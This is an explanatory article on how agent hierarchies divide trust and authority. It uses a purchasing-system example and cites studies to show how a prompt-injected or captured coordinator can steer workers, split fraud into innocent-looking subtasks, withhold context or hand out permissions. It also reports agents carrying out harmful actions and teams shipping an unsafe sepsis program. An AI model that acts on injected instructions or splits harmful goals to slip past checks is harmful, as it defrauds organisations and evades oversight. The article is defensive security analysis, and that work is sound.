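# Trust between coordinator, supervisor and worker agents, and how one compromised agent can take over a hierarchy

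## How agent hierarchies divide work, trust and authority

An agent hierarchy is a group of AI agents in which some agents hand out work and others carry it out and report back. Companies use them to answer support tickets, review code and investigate questions too large for one agent. Each agent acts on messages from the levels above and below it, so the security of the hierarchy depends on what each agent accepts from the others and what the surrounding software lets it do.

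The agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that only generate text, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. The scaffolding works in a loop. It sends the model a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffolding then runs the tool, adds the output to the record and calls the model again. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a survey of 66 studies, that when an attacker misleads a chatbot, the damage often stops at a bad answer. A misled agent, however, can alter a file or send an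 email, and at the next step of the loop it reads the changed state back as fact.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) advises builders to start with a single agent, which can do a great deal with good tools. The company has seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then match the results with a better prompt for a single agent. But it found that several agents consistently do better in some situations. One is when irrelevant text builds up in a model's context (the text it has in front of it when it replies), which can make its replies worse. In Anthropic's example, a support agent that looks up an order takes in more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of purchase history. A separate lookup agent can read all of it and pass on only the 50 to 100 tokens that are relevant. Separate agents can also search different parts of a subject at the same time. Specialisation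 helps too, since an agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to pick the right one. Multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent work.

Researchers had reasons to organize agents in hierarchies before LLMs. Moore (2025) lists several in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*: flat groups struggle to communicate as they grow, upper levels can plan over longer periods while lower levels act, and a clear order of who guides whom reduces indecision. A central agent may also catch mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites measurements that put errors at 17.2 times the single-agent level when agents worked independently and 4.4 times under central coordination. Both arrangements did worse than a single agent, which fits Anthropic's advice. The paper attributes the gap between them to the central agent, which sees every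 worker's output and can notice inconsistencies. Its derivation assumes that workers err independently of one another and that the central agent catches a steady share of the errors. Honest mistakes may fit these assumptions, but the assumptions fail if an attacker chooses errors that the central agent will miss, or controls the central agent itself.

### Four roles

A coordinator splits a task into subtasks, chooses a worker for each and instructs it. Most papers call the coordinator an orchestrator, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that "supervisor", "manager" and "planner" are also in use. According to the guide, the coordinator also gives each worker the part of the context it needs, merges the results and retries when a worker fails. All communication runs through the coordinator.

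Workers carry out the subtasks with their own tools, and they are often deliberately given limited context. In *ODSA* (2026), a problem-solving system, each worker is a fresh call to the model that sees only the problem and the action the coordinator assigned to it. This keeps irrelevant material out of the worker's context, but it also leaves the worker with little information for recognizing when an instruction makes no sense in the larger task.

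A supervisor sits between levels of the hierarchy, checks or summarises workers' output, and reports upward. Papers use the word in two senses. The "Supervisor Agent" of *AstroGenesis* (2026), a system for astrophysical research, interprets the user's query, picks the specialised agents and combines their outputs, which makes it a coordinator. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025), the supervisor reviews other agents' steps and can approve a step, offer guidance, or replace an observation that contains errors or runs too long. The word is best kept for this reviewing role, because coordinating work and reviewing it are different jobs. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) makes this point about systems that generate code, whose orchestrators confirm that an agent followed the protocol and declared itself finished, but not that its output is correct. The paper argues that organisations get into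 trouble when they treat that confirmation as evidence of correct output.

At the top, a management agent sets goals, budgets or priorities from reports, without seeing the underlying records. Moore observes that too much data from below overwhelms a leader, while too little leaves it unaware of conditions at lower levels. Summaries are the usual compromise, and whoever writes them largely decides what the top level knows.

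### A purchasing system

The running example is a company that has handed its purchasing to six agents. A management agent sets a budget for each supplier. A supervisor compiles reports on spending and deliveries. A coordinator assigns tasks to three workers: an invoice reader, a supplier-record editor and a payment agent.

| Agent | What the software lets it do | Whose messages it believes |
|---|---|---|
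| Management agent | Set each supplier's budget | The supervisor |
| Supervisor | Read what the workers return; send reports to the management agent | The three workers |
| Coordinator | Assign tasks to the three workers | The management agent and the three workers |
| Invoice reader | Open incoming invoices and delivery notes | The coordinator; it also takes facts from the documents |
| Supplier-record editor | Change any supplier's details, including the bank account | The coordinator |
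| Payment agent | Send any sum to the account on a supplier's record | The coordinator |

On an ordinary day, an invoice for $4,200 arrives. The coordinator tells the invoice reader to extract the details, and the reader returns the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. The coordinator compares the amount with the supplier's budget and tells the payment agent to pay. The payment agent sends the money and reports the payment. The supervisor adds it to its monthly report, which the management agent reads before setting the next budget. In this basic version, the budget is only a number in the coordinator's context, and no software checks payments against it.

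Six cyber security agencies from five countries have warned about a similar system with a single agent at its centre. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), an organisation gives one procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of its access, which is enough to modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions. Dividing the job among six agents with narrower access should help, but how much depends on the right-hand column of the table.

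### What passes between the levels

Instructions go down the hierarchy and results come up. "Pay this supplier $4,200" is an instruction, and the amount the invoice reader finds is a result. Agents also send status messages, such as that a task is complete, a file would not open, or a record needs attention before work can continue. The coordinator uses even these routine messages to decide what to do next. If the invoice reader reports that a scan is illegible, the coordinator may ask for another copy, try another worker or delay the payment.

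Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, distinguish data, the content that agents produce, from metadata, which covers status reports, error messages and progress updates. They separate the two because metadata can change which agent acts next even when the content is well protected. For example, a filter that checks every invoice amount would not catch a false report that a task has failed.

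All of these messages usually reach the receiving model as plain text. In Anthropic's sample code for the support system, the program turns the lookup agent's answer into a short string and pastes it into the main agent's next prompt, ahead of the customer's question. In *ODSA*, the workers' solutions return as the next message in the coordinator's conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool outputs also typically enter an agent's context without explicit marking of how far to trust them.

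Unlike a conventional database, a language model does not keep commands apart from the data they operate on. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model only predicts the next token, whether the developer meant the text as an instruction or as data. Developers can make attacks harder by labelling the parts of a prompt and training models to give some parts priority. But the model processes a label as more text, so the label's effect is probabilistic.

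The source of a claim is also easily lost as agents pass the claim along. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) reports that critical details are often lost or summarized away after several handoffs through a coordinator. The management agent may read that a supplier delivered on time, with no indication that the claim comes from a delivery note the supplier wrote itself.

### Trust is separate from authority

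An agent trusts a statement when it acts on it as true, and trusts a request when it acts on it as proper. This trust depends on how the model responds to text, so it can vary with the wording of a message or from one run to the next. An agent's authority is the set of actions the surrounding software lets it carry out, which depends on its credentials, its permissions and the tools the scaffolding offers. A persuasive message can change what the invoice reader believes, but it cannot give that agent a payment tool.

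Baek and colleagues argue that a system's layout does not determine its security, because two systems with the same connections can treat identity and authority differently. They ask whether software enforces attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may only shrink as tasks move down the chain, and whether a subordinate can end up with more authority than its role needs.

The purchasing system shows that an agent's authority can differ greatly from the trust other agents place in it. The supervisor cannot move any money, but it is the management agent's only source of information, so a false report can shift next quarter's budget from one supplier to another. The payment agent is in nearly the opposite position, because it can empty the company's account even if no other agent trusts its messages. Either trust or authority can make an agent a single point of compromise, meaning that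 an attacker who captures only that agent controls most of the system's actions or decisions.

Chu describes a "principal hierarchy", a strict order of sources with the developer first, then the operator who deploys the system, the user, and finally the environment (web pages, documents, tool outputs). When two sources conflict, the agent should follow the higher one. Chu finds that in practice most agents implicitly treat material from the environment as highly trusted. Other agents are hard to place in this order because the trust they receive usually comes with their role. A coordinator's message is trusted because it comes from the coordinator, even if its content originally came from an invoice.

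Absolute trust, the extreme case, means that an agent acts on another's message without checking where it came from, whether it is true, or whether the sender may ask for the action. For example, the payment agent might pay a supplier $40,000 on request without confirming that the coordinator sent the request, that an invoice exists, or that the coordinator may order a payment of that size. Any one of these checks can fail while the other two pass. A genuine message from the coordinator may still rest on a false invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first "and others".

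### Compromise, prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent is compromised when its outputs serve an attacker, even if the model itself is untouched. For example, an intruder could edit a supervisor's standing instructions so that its reports leave out one supplier's late deliveries. Stealing an agent's credentials has a similar effect, because other agents will mistake the thief's messages for that agent's. A malicious company that provides the model or one of the tools can also compromise an agent, and so can text that an outsider plants where the agent will read it.

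The last of these routes is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads and the agent treats the text as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line addressed to the model in their CV, and the model approves the candidate. This is indirect prompt injection, because the candidate had no access to the system and only wrote a document it later processed. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types into the agent's own input channel. The purchasing company is exposed mainly to the indirect kind, because its invoice reader opens documents that outsiders wrote.

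A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

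The compiler used its own permission to write to a file that the customer had no right to touch. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the licence, and the lack of any way to specify which one applied to a given file. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until somebody added the licence. The supplier-record editor could fail in much the same way. The editor is allowed to change bank details in the company's database, though a supplier is not. If a supplier's request reaches the editor as an instruction from the coordinator, the editor will use its own permission to carry it out.

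David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy by making it use the right authority for each request, but a model can't reliably tell whose request it is reading. In a hierarchy, an outsider's request may pass through several agents before it reaches one with the authority to act on it. Triedman and colleagues observe that multi-agent systems trust their workers to report the status of their tasks correctly, so an outsider's request can pass back up the hierarchy as a trusted agent's output. The invoice reader has no permission to pay anyone, but the coordinator trusts its reports, and the payment agent trusts the coordinator.

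## When one agent is a single point of compromise

How much an attacker gains by capturing one agent depends on which other agents act on its messages and what those agents can do. The following working definition combines the two. It is original and not a standard term of the field. Draw an arrow from agent u to agent v if v acts on u's messages unchecked, then follow the arrows out from u as far as they lead. The *reach* of u is its own authority plus the authority of every agent along the way. If A(v) is the set of actions within agent v's authority, then

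R(u) = A(u) ∪ A(v₁) ∪ A(v₂) ∪ …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the agents that the arrows lead to from u. An agent is a single point of compromise when its reach covers most of what the system can do.

Deciding what counts as "most" takes judgement, because permission to send money matters more than permission to open a delivery note. Reach also describes the worst case, since an attack can fail even where an arrow shows that no check would block it. The receiving model may ignore the attack, or the message format may be too narrow to carry it. For example, a management agent that can send the coordinator only one number per supplier can ruin a budget, but it can't specify which bank account to pay.

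### Reach in the purchasing system

If trust runs only downward between the coordinator and its three workers, the workers do whatever the coordinator asks, and the coordinator checks everything they send back. Arrows then lead from the coordinator to each worker, and none lead back. If an attacker captures the invoice reader, the coordinator's check stops its false readings. A captured payment agent does more harm because it can send any sum, but only to the account on a supplier's record. To steal the money, an outsider needs the record editor's authority to put a new account on the record, and then the payment agent's authority to pay it. The coordinator is the only agent whose capture would give the outsider both kinds of authority.

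In the company's basic version, however, the coordinator believes its workers. Each worker now has an arrow to the coordinator, whose arrows lead to the other two workers, so all four agents, including the invoice reader, have the same reach, which is everything the group can do.

The upper levels add a longer loop, from the workers through the supervisor and the management agent back to the coordinator, so the supervisor is three arrows away from the payment agent. Checking only what workers tell the coordinator would not confine them, because a false result could still go up through the supervisor and come back down as a budget. If every upward message had to pass a check, only the coordinator and the management agent above it would still reach all three workers.

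### Failure, entry points and shared faults

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the service. If the coordinator in a payment system crashes, invoices go unpaid, but if an attacker captures it, payments continue and the money goes elsewhere. Adding a backup coordinator, the usual remedy for failure, can make compromise more likely. The backup keeps invoices moving after a crash, but if the workers obey either coordinator, an attacker can control all of them by capturing either one.

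In the purchasing system, the attacker's entry point is most likely the invoice reader, the most exposed agent. Capturing it gives the attacker as much power as capturing the coordinator if trust runs in both directions. If trust runs only downward, the invoice reader has little reach, and the attacker still has to find a way to the coordinator, which opens no outside documents.

Agents that run on the same model also share its weaknesses. Text that fools one of them may well fool the others, and a malicious model provider could alter all of them at once. The arrows do not show this danger because the fault does not travel in messages between agents.

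### The odds of a full takeover

Suppose the company now has 12 workers under one coordinator, and each of the 13 agents independently has a 1% chance of being compromised. If trust runs only downward, the attacker needs the coordinator, so the chance of a full takeover is 1%. (Compromising all 12 workers separately would give the attacker nearly as much control, but the chance of that is one in 10²⁴.) If trust runs in both directions, compromising any one agent is enough. The chance that none of the 13 is compromised is 0.99¹³, or about 88%, so the chance of a takeover is about 12%. With 100 workers, it would be 64%, but still 1% if trust ran only downward.

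With downward-only trust, the chance that an attacker compromises at least one of the 12 workers is still about 11%, but the attacker then gets one worker's authority instead of everyone's. In *From Thinker to Society*, a survey of agent security, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that threats to groups of agents do not follow linearly from the flaws of individual agents. The company is a simple example, because the agents and their 1% chance of compromise stay the same and only who trusts whom changes.

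In practice, some agents are more exposed than others, which widens the gap in takeover risk between two-way and downward trust. If a worker that reads outside documents had a 5% chance of compromise and the coordinator had a 0.2% chance, the risk of a takeover would be at least 5% with trust in both directions, compared with 0.2% when workers trust the coordinator but it doesn't trust them.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* that most multi-agent systems run all their agents on one model. In the extreme case, the same text fools every agent or none. The attacker then has one chance instead of 13, so the risk under two-way trust drops from 12% to 1%. But the direction of trust no longer matters, because an attack that succeeds compromises the coordinator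 and all 12 workers. Shared weaknesses also make checks less effective. If a worker and the agent that checks it each fall for 1% of attacks, an attack gets past both once in 10,000 tries when their failures are independent, but once in 100 when they fall for the same attacks. Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes.

### Where the faulty agent sits

A coordinator is designed to communicate with all its workers, so hierarchy itself seems to be what makes one compromised agent dangerous. Several research groups have tested this by placing faulty agents at different positions in differently structured networks.

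*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) provides the most direct test. Groups of six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds while one agent, the attacker, defended a wrong answer throughout. In some groups, every agent talked to every other. Others formed a star, in which a hub exchanged messages with five "leaves" that had no contact with each other. The researchers measured how often the attacker turned an honest agent from the right answer to a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right without an attacker. The attacker succeeded 65% of the time from the hub, 33% in the fully connected group and 24% from a leaf. These figures are averages over six models. Overall vulnerability varied a good deal between models, but the order of the three results held across model families.

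Abedini and colleagues explain the order with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people revise their opinions in groups. An agent's belief in the next round is a mixture of its original belief, its current belief and its neighbours' current beliefs:

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here sᵢ is agent i's original belief, bᵢ(t) its belief in round t, γᵢ its attachment to the original belief, αᵢ its resistance to its peers, and wᵢⱼ the share of its attention that goes to neighbour j. The researchers fitted the equation afterwards to the beliefs the agents reported; the agents do not calculate it themselves. It explained between 85% and 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the question set.

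If honest agents have no attachment to their original beliefs (γ = 0) and any openness to their peers, a single agent that never changes its mind eventually converts all of them, wherever it sits. This closely resembles unchecked trust in both directions, where every agent's reach is the whole system. If honest agents keep some attachment, the attacker gets only a share of the final average opinion, and its position decides how large. Let ψ be the weight an honest agent ends up giving to its neighbours as against its own original belief. An attacker at the hub of a group of N agents then has a share of

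1/N + ψ(N − 1)/N.

With six agents, ψ = 0.5 and equal attention to all neighbours, the attacker's share is 58% at the hub, 31% in a fully connected group and 23% on a leaf. These shares are not the same quantity as the measured success rates, though they fall in the same order. As honest agents join, the share of an attacker on a leaf or in a fully connected group shrinks towards zero. The hub's share never falls below ψ, so a company can't dilute a bad coordinator's influence beyond that point by adding workers.

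The experiment differs from a working hierarchy because its agents only argued over quiz questions and the hub could not give the others orders. A real coordinator may have more influence than the hub did, since a worker with little context often has no answer of its own to defend, but it may have less where software limits what it can order.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, made six of seven agents faulty. In a star network, accuracy depended on where the one sound agent was placed. When it was the hub, 94% of the agents' final answers to a set of safety questions were right, compared with 34% when it was a leaf under a faulty hub. On mathematics problems, the figures were 87% and 74%. In a further experiment, agents adopted a neighbour's answer if a probe of the models' internal states rated it as more confident than their own. All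 seven agents ended up right when the sound one was the hub, but only two did when it was a leaf, probably because the hub was the leaf's only neighbour and so the only agent it could correct.

The results show how well a good answer spreads from the centre, but they provide little evidence about attackers. The "malicious" agents were running a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo where the sound agent ran GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues used only ten questions per task, which they chose to separate the two models. They report that their networks often tolerated more faulty members than the classical limit allows, which is fewer than a third. That limit accounts for members that lie deliberately, which the weaker models did not do.

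The older study by Huang and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since it found that hierarchies were the most resilient arrangement. The researchers put one faulty agent into each of six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made hard-to-spot mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. Average performance across four tasks fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk as equals, and 23.7% in linear ones, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors), so the ranking is more dependable than the exact figures.

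Both hierarchical systems were resilient because the faulty agent was a subordinate, a debater in one and a problem-solver in the other, while the judge or critic that produced the final output stayed sound. Huang and colleagues credit the resilience to this higher agent, which saw several answers to the same question and could reject a bad one. They also tested a fault in the agent that handed out the work, but only in a flat and a linear system. The scores on a programming test were then 25.3 in the flat system and 22.0 in the linear one, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 when the faulty agent was one doing the work. In the flat system, the agent that received the instructions had trouble recognizing bad ones because its role was to follow them.

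The three studies are therefore compatible. A hierarchy can tolerate a bad worker if the agent above it is sound and has something to compare the worker's output with. The purchasing company has one invoice reader, so its coordinator sees only one version of each invoice and gets little of the protection that Huang and colleagues measured.

### Removing the coordinator

If a compromised hub does the most damage, one response is to have no hub. Such a decentralized system also has the advantage that no single crash can stop it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on one of these systems, AgentNet, in which each agent does the part of a task it can handle and forwards the rest to a peer it chooses. No agent holds the whole plan. The tests used teams of four agents, with one chosen at random to be malicious, and each agent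 had only some of the facts needed for the task.

Without an attacker, teams running GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91% of the tasks. When the malicious agent gave the user a false answer, or rewrote the task before forwarding it, the team failed every otherwise solvable task that reached that agent. Corrupting an intermediate result made 46% of such tasks fail. Decentralisation gave some protection, because only about 70% of tasks reached the malicious agent, whereas a captured coordinator would have seen them all. But once a task did reach the malicious agent, the agents further along acted on what it forwarded.

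A malicious agent can also become the coordinator of a system that has none. In another of the attacks, the malicious agent forwarded a task that named it as coordinator. The other agents accepted this and routed their work through it, although no software had given it the role. Accuracy fell only to 79%, but tasks took about 12 times as many steps and nearly six times as many input tokens. The attack was meant to waste time and money, and a malicious agent in that position could presumably do more harm.

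Such attacks are hard to trace because no agent sees a whole task. Laws and colleagues made the agents sign every message and link it cryptographically to the one before, which leaves a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. A language model acting as auditor then reads the record and names a culprit. Across 13 kinds of attack, the malicious agent was among those blamed 98% of the time. Four kinds broke the signing rules, so the agents caught them during the task, but they could narrow the blame only to two agents. The auditor investigated the rest afterward. It assumed that an attack had occurred and that one agent was responsible, so the 98% doesn't measure how often it would accuse an honest team. The design also requires everyone to trust the auditor, which brings back one central party.

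Agents can also do without a coordinator by negotiating the plan together. Laws and colleagues write that such systems resist malicious members because no single agent controls how the task is divided. Negotiation takes many rounds of communication, which use time and tokens.

### What a coordinator is good for

The best evidence in favour of coordinators comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using the same tools, prompts and computing budgets for each. The figures of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator come from this study. Teams of equals that debated their answers scored 7.8, and teams that combined a coordinator with some direct contact between workers scored 5.1.

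The figures estimate how much extra computational work coordination failures cause, not how many more tasks fail. Teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* presents the larger figures alongside a theorem under which n agents can multiply the failure rate by at most n. The teams in the experiments had no more than four agents, so 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. Kim and colleagues also found that once they allowed for other features of coordination, such as efficiency, this kind of error amplification did not significantly predict team performance.

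The gap between 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams reflects the value of checking as well as the value of having a centre. The independent agents' outputs were joined together at the end without being compared or voted on, while the coordinator in a centralised team could catch errors before combining the results. Debating teams are the fairer comparison, because their members also saw each other's work. On financial analysis, debating teams beat a single agent by 75% and coordinated teams beat it by 81%. On ordinary office tasks, debating teams did 6% better than a single agent and coordinated teams did 1% worse. On a planning game, all the teams did much worse than a single agent.

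None of these agents was under attack, so the results support using a sound coordinator only to catch accidental mistakes. On that point, they agree with what Zheng and colleagues saw when the sound agent was at the hub.

Having a coordinator also does not guarantee that anyone is checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model and none of them compromised. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower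 than the single agent's program did. Results depended heavily on the task. With the same model, the gap was only three points when the job was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

The manager had split the sepsis program into eight modules, and the coders mostly kept to their own. Teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the safety gap on this task, though they explained the smaller gap on the recommender less well. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the experiments in which bystanders were slower to help when others were present. Safety scores did not reliably recover when the manager reviewed each module, or when coders had to refer every safety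 concern to it.

The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, with a safety lead. The lead was one of the eight coders, was responsible for the safety of the whole program, and could change any file. In an honest team, the lead can use that permission to repair faults that fall between modules. But an attacker who captured the lead could put a fault in any module, and the other coders had good reason to leave safety to the lead. Reviewers who could only withhold approval and request changes would be much less dangerous in an attacker's hands. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested such reviewers, with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system, but the reviewers did not reliably close the gap.

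## How a compromised coordinator controls workers

An attacker who takes over the purchasing company's coordinator can steal money even though the coordinator can't pay a supplier or change a bank account itself. This is possible because the coordinator decides which worker acts and what information to share with each worker or withhold.

### Choosing workers and wording tasks

The software doesn't require the coordinator to have an invoice read before it orders a payment. A compromised coordinator can skip the invoice reader, so the company can pay out money without an invoice. The supervisor then gets a payment report but no invoice data to check it against.

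The coordinator also decides where in the plan a false claim enters, and some places matter more than others. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSTEER*, measured the difference in plans drawn up by a coordinator running GPT-4o mini. They froze each plan, told the agent on one subtask to push a false conclusion, and left the other agents alone. Then they repeated this for every other subtask. A model acting as judge scored the final answer each time, which gave each subtask an influence of

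I = (10 − r) + m

where r is how well the final answer matches the correct one, on a scale that ends at 10, and m is how close it comes to the attacker's conclusion.

The researchers then wrote two misleading arguments, one tailored to the most influential subtask and the other to the least influential, and added each in turn to the original request. Across 108 tasks with the plan still frozen, the first argument changed the final answer to the attacker's conclusion 27.8% of the time and the second 16.7%. When the coordinator could make a new plan after reading the argument, the first no longer did better (21.3% against 25.0%). An outside attacker therefore can't rely on knowing which subtask matters most. A compromised coordinator is closer to the frozen case, since it writes the plan and can keep it unchanged.

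Workers receive all their instructions from the coordinator. A compromised coordinator can present a fraudulent change of bank details as a routine update, and the worker that edits supplier records has no letter from the supplier to check it against. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on how agents should delegate tasks, lists malicious delegators as a separate threat from malicious workers. A malicious delegator may assign plainly illegal tasks, word tasks to get past a worker's safety filters, or use tasks to find a worker's weaknesses.

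The wording of a task affects what a worker checks. In a test case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), a study of how agents' identities influence the coordinators that use them, an honest coordinator running GPT-5.6 Sol had one worker add a harmless rule to a memory file. It asked a second worker to verify the rule's wording, placement and formatting. In the next session, the user widened the rule so that it skipped permission checks for system directories. The second worker again verified the wording and did not assess the effect on security. One of the agents available to the coordinator was pursuing the attacker's goal, so the wording may not be the whole explanation. When the user then asked to see a protected system file, the coordinator told both workers to assess the request before anyone acted, a step that a compromised coordinator would leave out, and it did not open the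 file.

### Withholding context and splitting a goal

Suppose the record editor replaced a supplier's bank account an hour ago, and the payment agent now gets an instruction to pay that supplier $4,200. A clerk who knew about the change would probably phone the supplier. The payment agent knows only the name and the amount. The instruction doesn't look unusual to it, because workers also get little context when the coordinator isn't compromised.

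The theft needs two tasks, a change to a supplier's bank details and a payment. Each is ordinary on its own, since suppliers sometimes change banks and invoices fall due. The fraud lies in combining them, and the coordinator is the only agent that sees both tasks as they happen.

Attackers have already used this division of labour against real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software used Claude to split each attack into technical tasks for Claude sub-agents. Each task looked legitimate in isolation, and the sub-agents could not see the wider operation. The attackers built this hierarchy themselves, so they did not need to compromise an existing coordinator, but the purchasing company's workers would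 be equally unable to see the operation their tasks served.

### Passing on permissions

In the purchasing company, each worker's permissions are fixed. Other systems let the coordinator create workers as it goes and choose their tools. If this company did the same, a compromised coordinator could give the invoice reader permission to edit supplier records. The agent that reads outsiders' documents could then also change where payments are sent.

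An honest coordinator can make the same mistake. In another case from *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, the coordinator let the worker with the safer advice describe a system's configuration, but gave the worker with the riskier advice the role, the scope and the permission to write lasting files. The coordinator divided the work this way before it judged either worker's response, so the safer worker's findings did not limit what the other one did. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) examined 1,488 chains of interaction between agents and reports that risk rose as agents trusted each other more.

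### The argument in premises

These powers suggest a simple argument:

1. Workers obey the coordinator.
2. Each worker sees only its own part of the task.
3. The workers' tools carry real authority.
4. Therefore, whoever controls the coordinator controls the workers, and everything their tools can do.

The second premise matters because workers refuse some instructions, and a worker that sees only a fragment of the task has less reason to refuse.

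### Obedience by design

Developers want workers to obey, since a worker that questioned every task would be useless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers the case in which Claude coordinates copies of itself. The coordinator acts as an operator or user for its subagents, so they should normally follow its instructions. The coordinator should treat whatever they send back, including any instructions, as information rather than orders. This policy is the downward-only trust of the earlier calculation.

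Claude should treat an operator like a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted" employer. It can follow reasonable instructions without being given reasons, but it should refuse to commit serious ethical violations and give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. Anthropic proposes asking whether an instruction makes sense for a legitimately operating business, a test that an instruction to pay a supplier $4,200 easily passes.

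Experiments are needed to show how often workers obey in practice. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs of agents, a "planner" that coordinates and an "executor" that does the work. It includes 84 ordinary tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel, and email and calendar management. It also includes 120 attack tasks, 40 each for harmful actions (such as setting up recurring payments to the attacker), leaks of private information, and attempts to exhaust the system's resources. A further 1,680 cases combine the ordinary tasks with the first two kinds of attack.

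The attacker could work through three surfaces. One was the user's request. Another was the traffic between the two agents, to which the attacker could add text. The last was the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell an agent what its role is. Altering a system prompt comes closest to capturing the agent, and it had these success rates:

| Attacker's goal | Models | Coordinator's instructions altered | Worker's instructions altered |
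|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | GPT | 84.4% | 70.9% |
| Harmful action | Gemini | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Privacy leak | Gemini | 76.8% | 63.2% |

The coordinator in these tests had one tool, which could only read data, so any harmful action that succeeded through the coordinator was carried out by the worker. Such actions succeeded in about 85% of runs with both model families, which is good support for the first premise.

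Dong and colleagues conclude that corrupting the coordinator does more damage because its errors spread through the whole plan. The tie for Gemini is an exception, which the design of the tests helps to explain. Each coordinator had only one worker, and that worker held all the tools for changing anything. An attacker who captured the worker had all the authority that a harmful action required, so capturing the coordinator added nothing. The theft at the purchasing company, by contrast, needs the authority of two workers. The tie suggests that capturing a coordinator gives an attacker more than capturing a worker largely when authority is divided among several workers, which was not the case in these tests.

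The coordinator was the better target for causing privacy leaks, perhaps because it could read the data itself and did not need the worker to find it.

Adding text to messages requires less access than rewriting an agent's instructions. With GPT models, harmful actions succeeded 82.0% of the time when the attacker's text reached the coordinator at the start, but 60.6% when the attacker added it to the coordinator's finished instructions to the worker. With Gemini, the rates were much closer, at 88.6% and 85.4%. Attacking the coordinator at the start may work better because a misled coordinator turns the attacker's goal into a proper subtask, while text added to an honest instruction can look out of place.

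All the figures in the table assume that the attacker can already edit an agent's instructions. They measure what a captured coordinator can do, and they give no indication of how often an outsider would get that far. (A coordinator can also fall to its own workers, by a different route.)

These tests are also weak evidence of whether a worker would refuse a coordinator it should refuse. When the user asked for a harmful action and nothing inside the system had been tampered with, the agents carried it out in 81% to 93% of runs. A recurring payment looks harmless to a model that believes the user wants it, so a corrupted coordinator had little resistance to overcome.

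### The reply that a trained worker will refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests no matter who makes them. If that training works, workers will obey a compromised coordinator only until it asks them to do something harmful.

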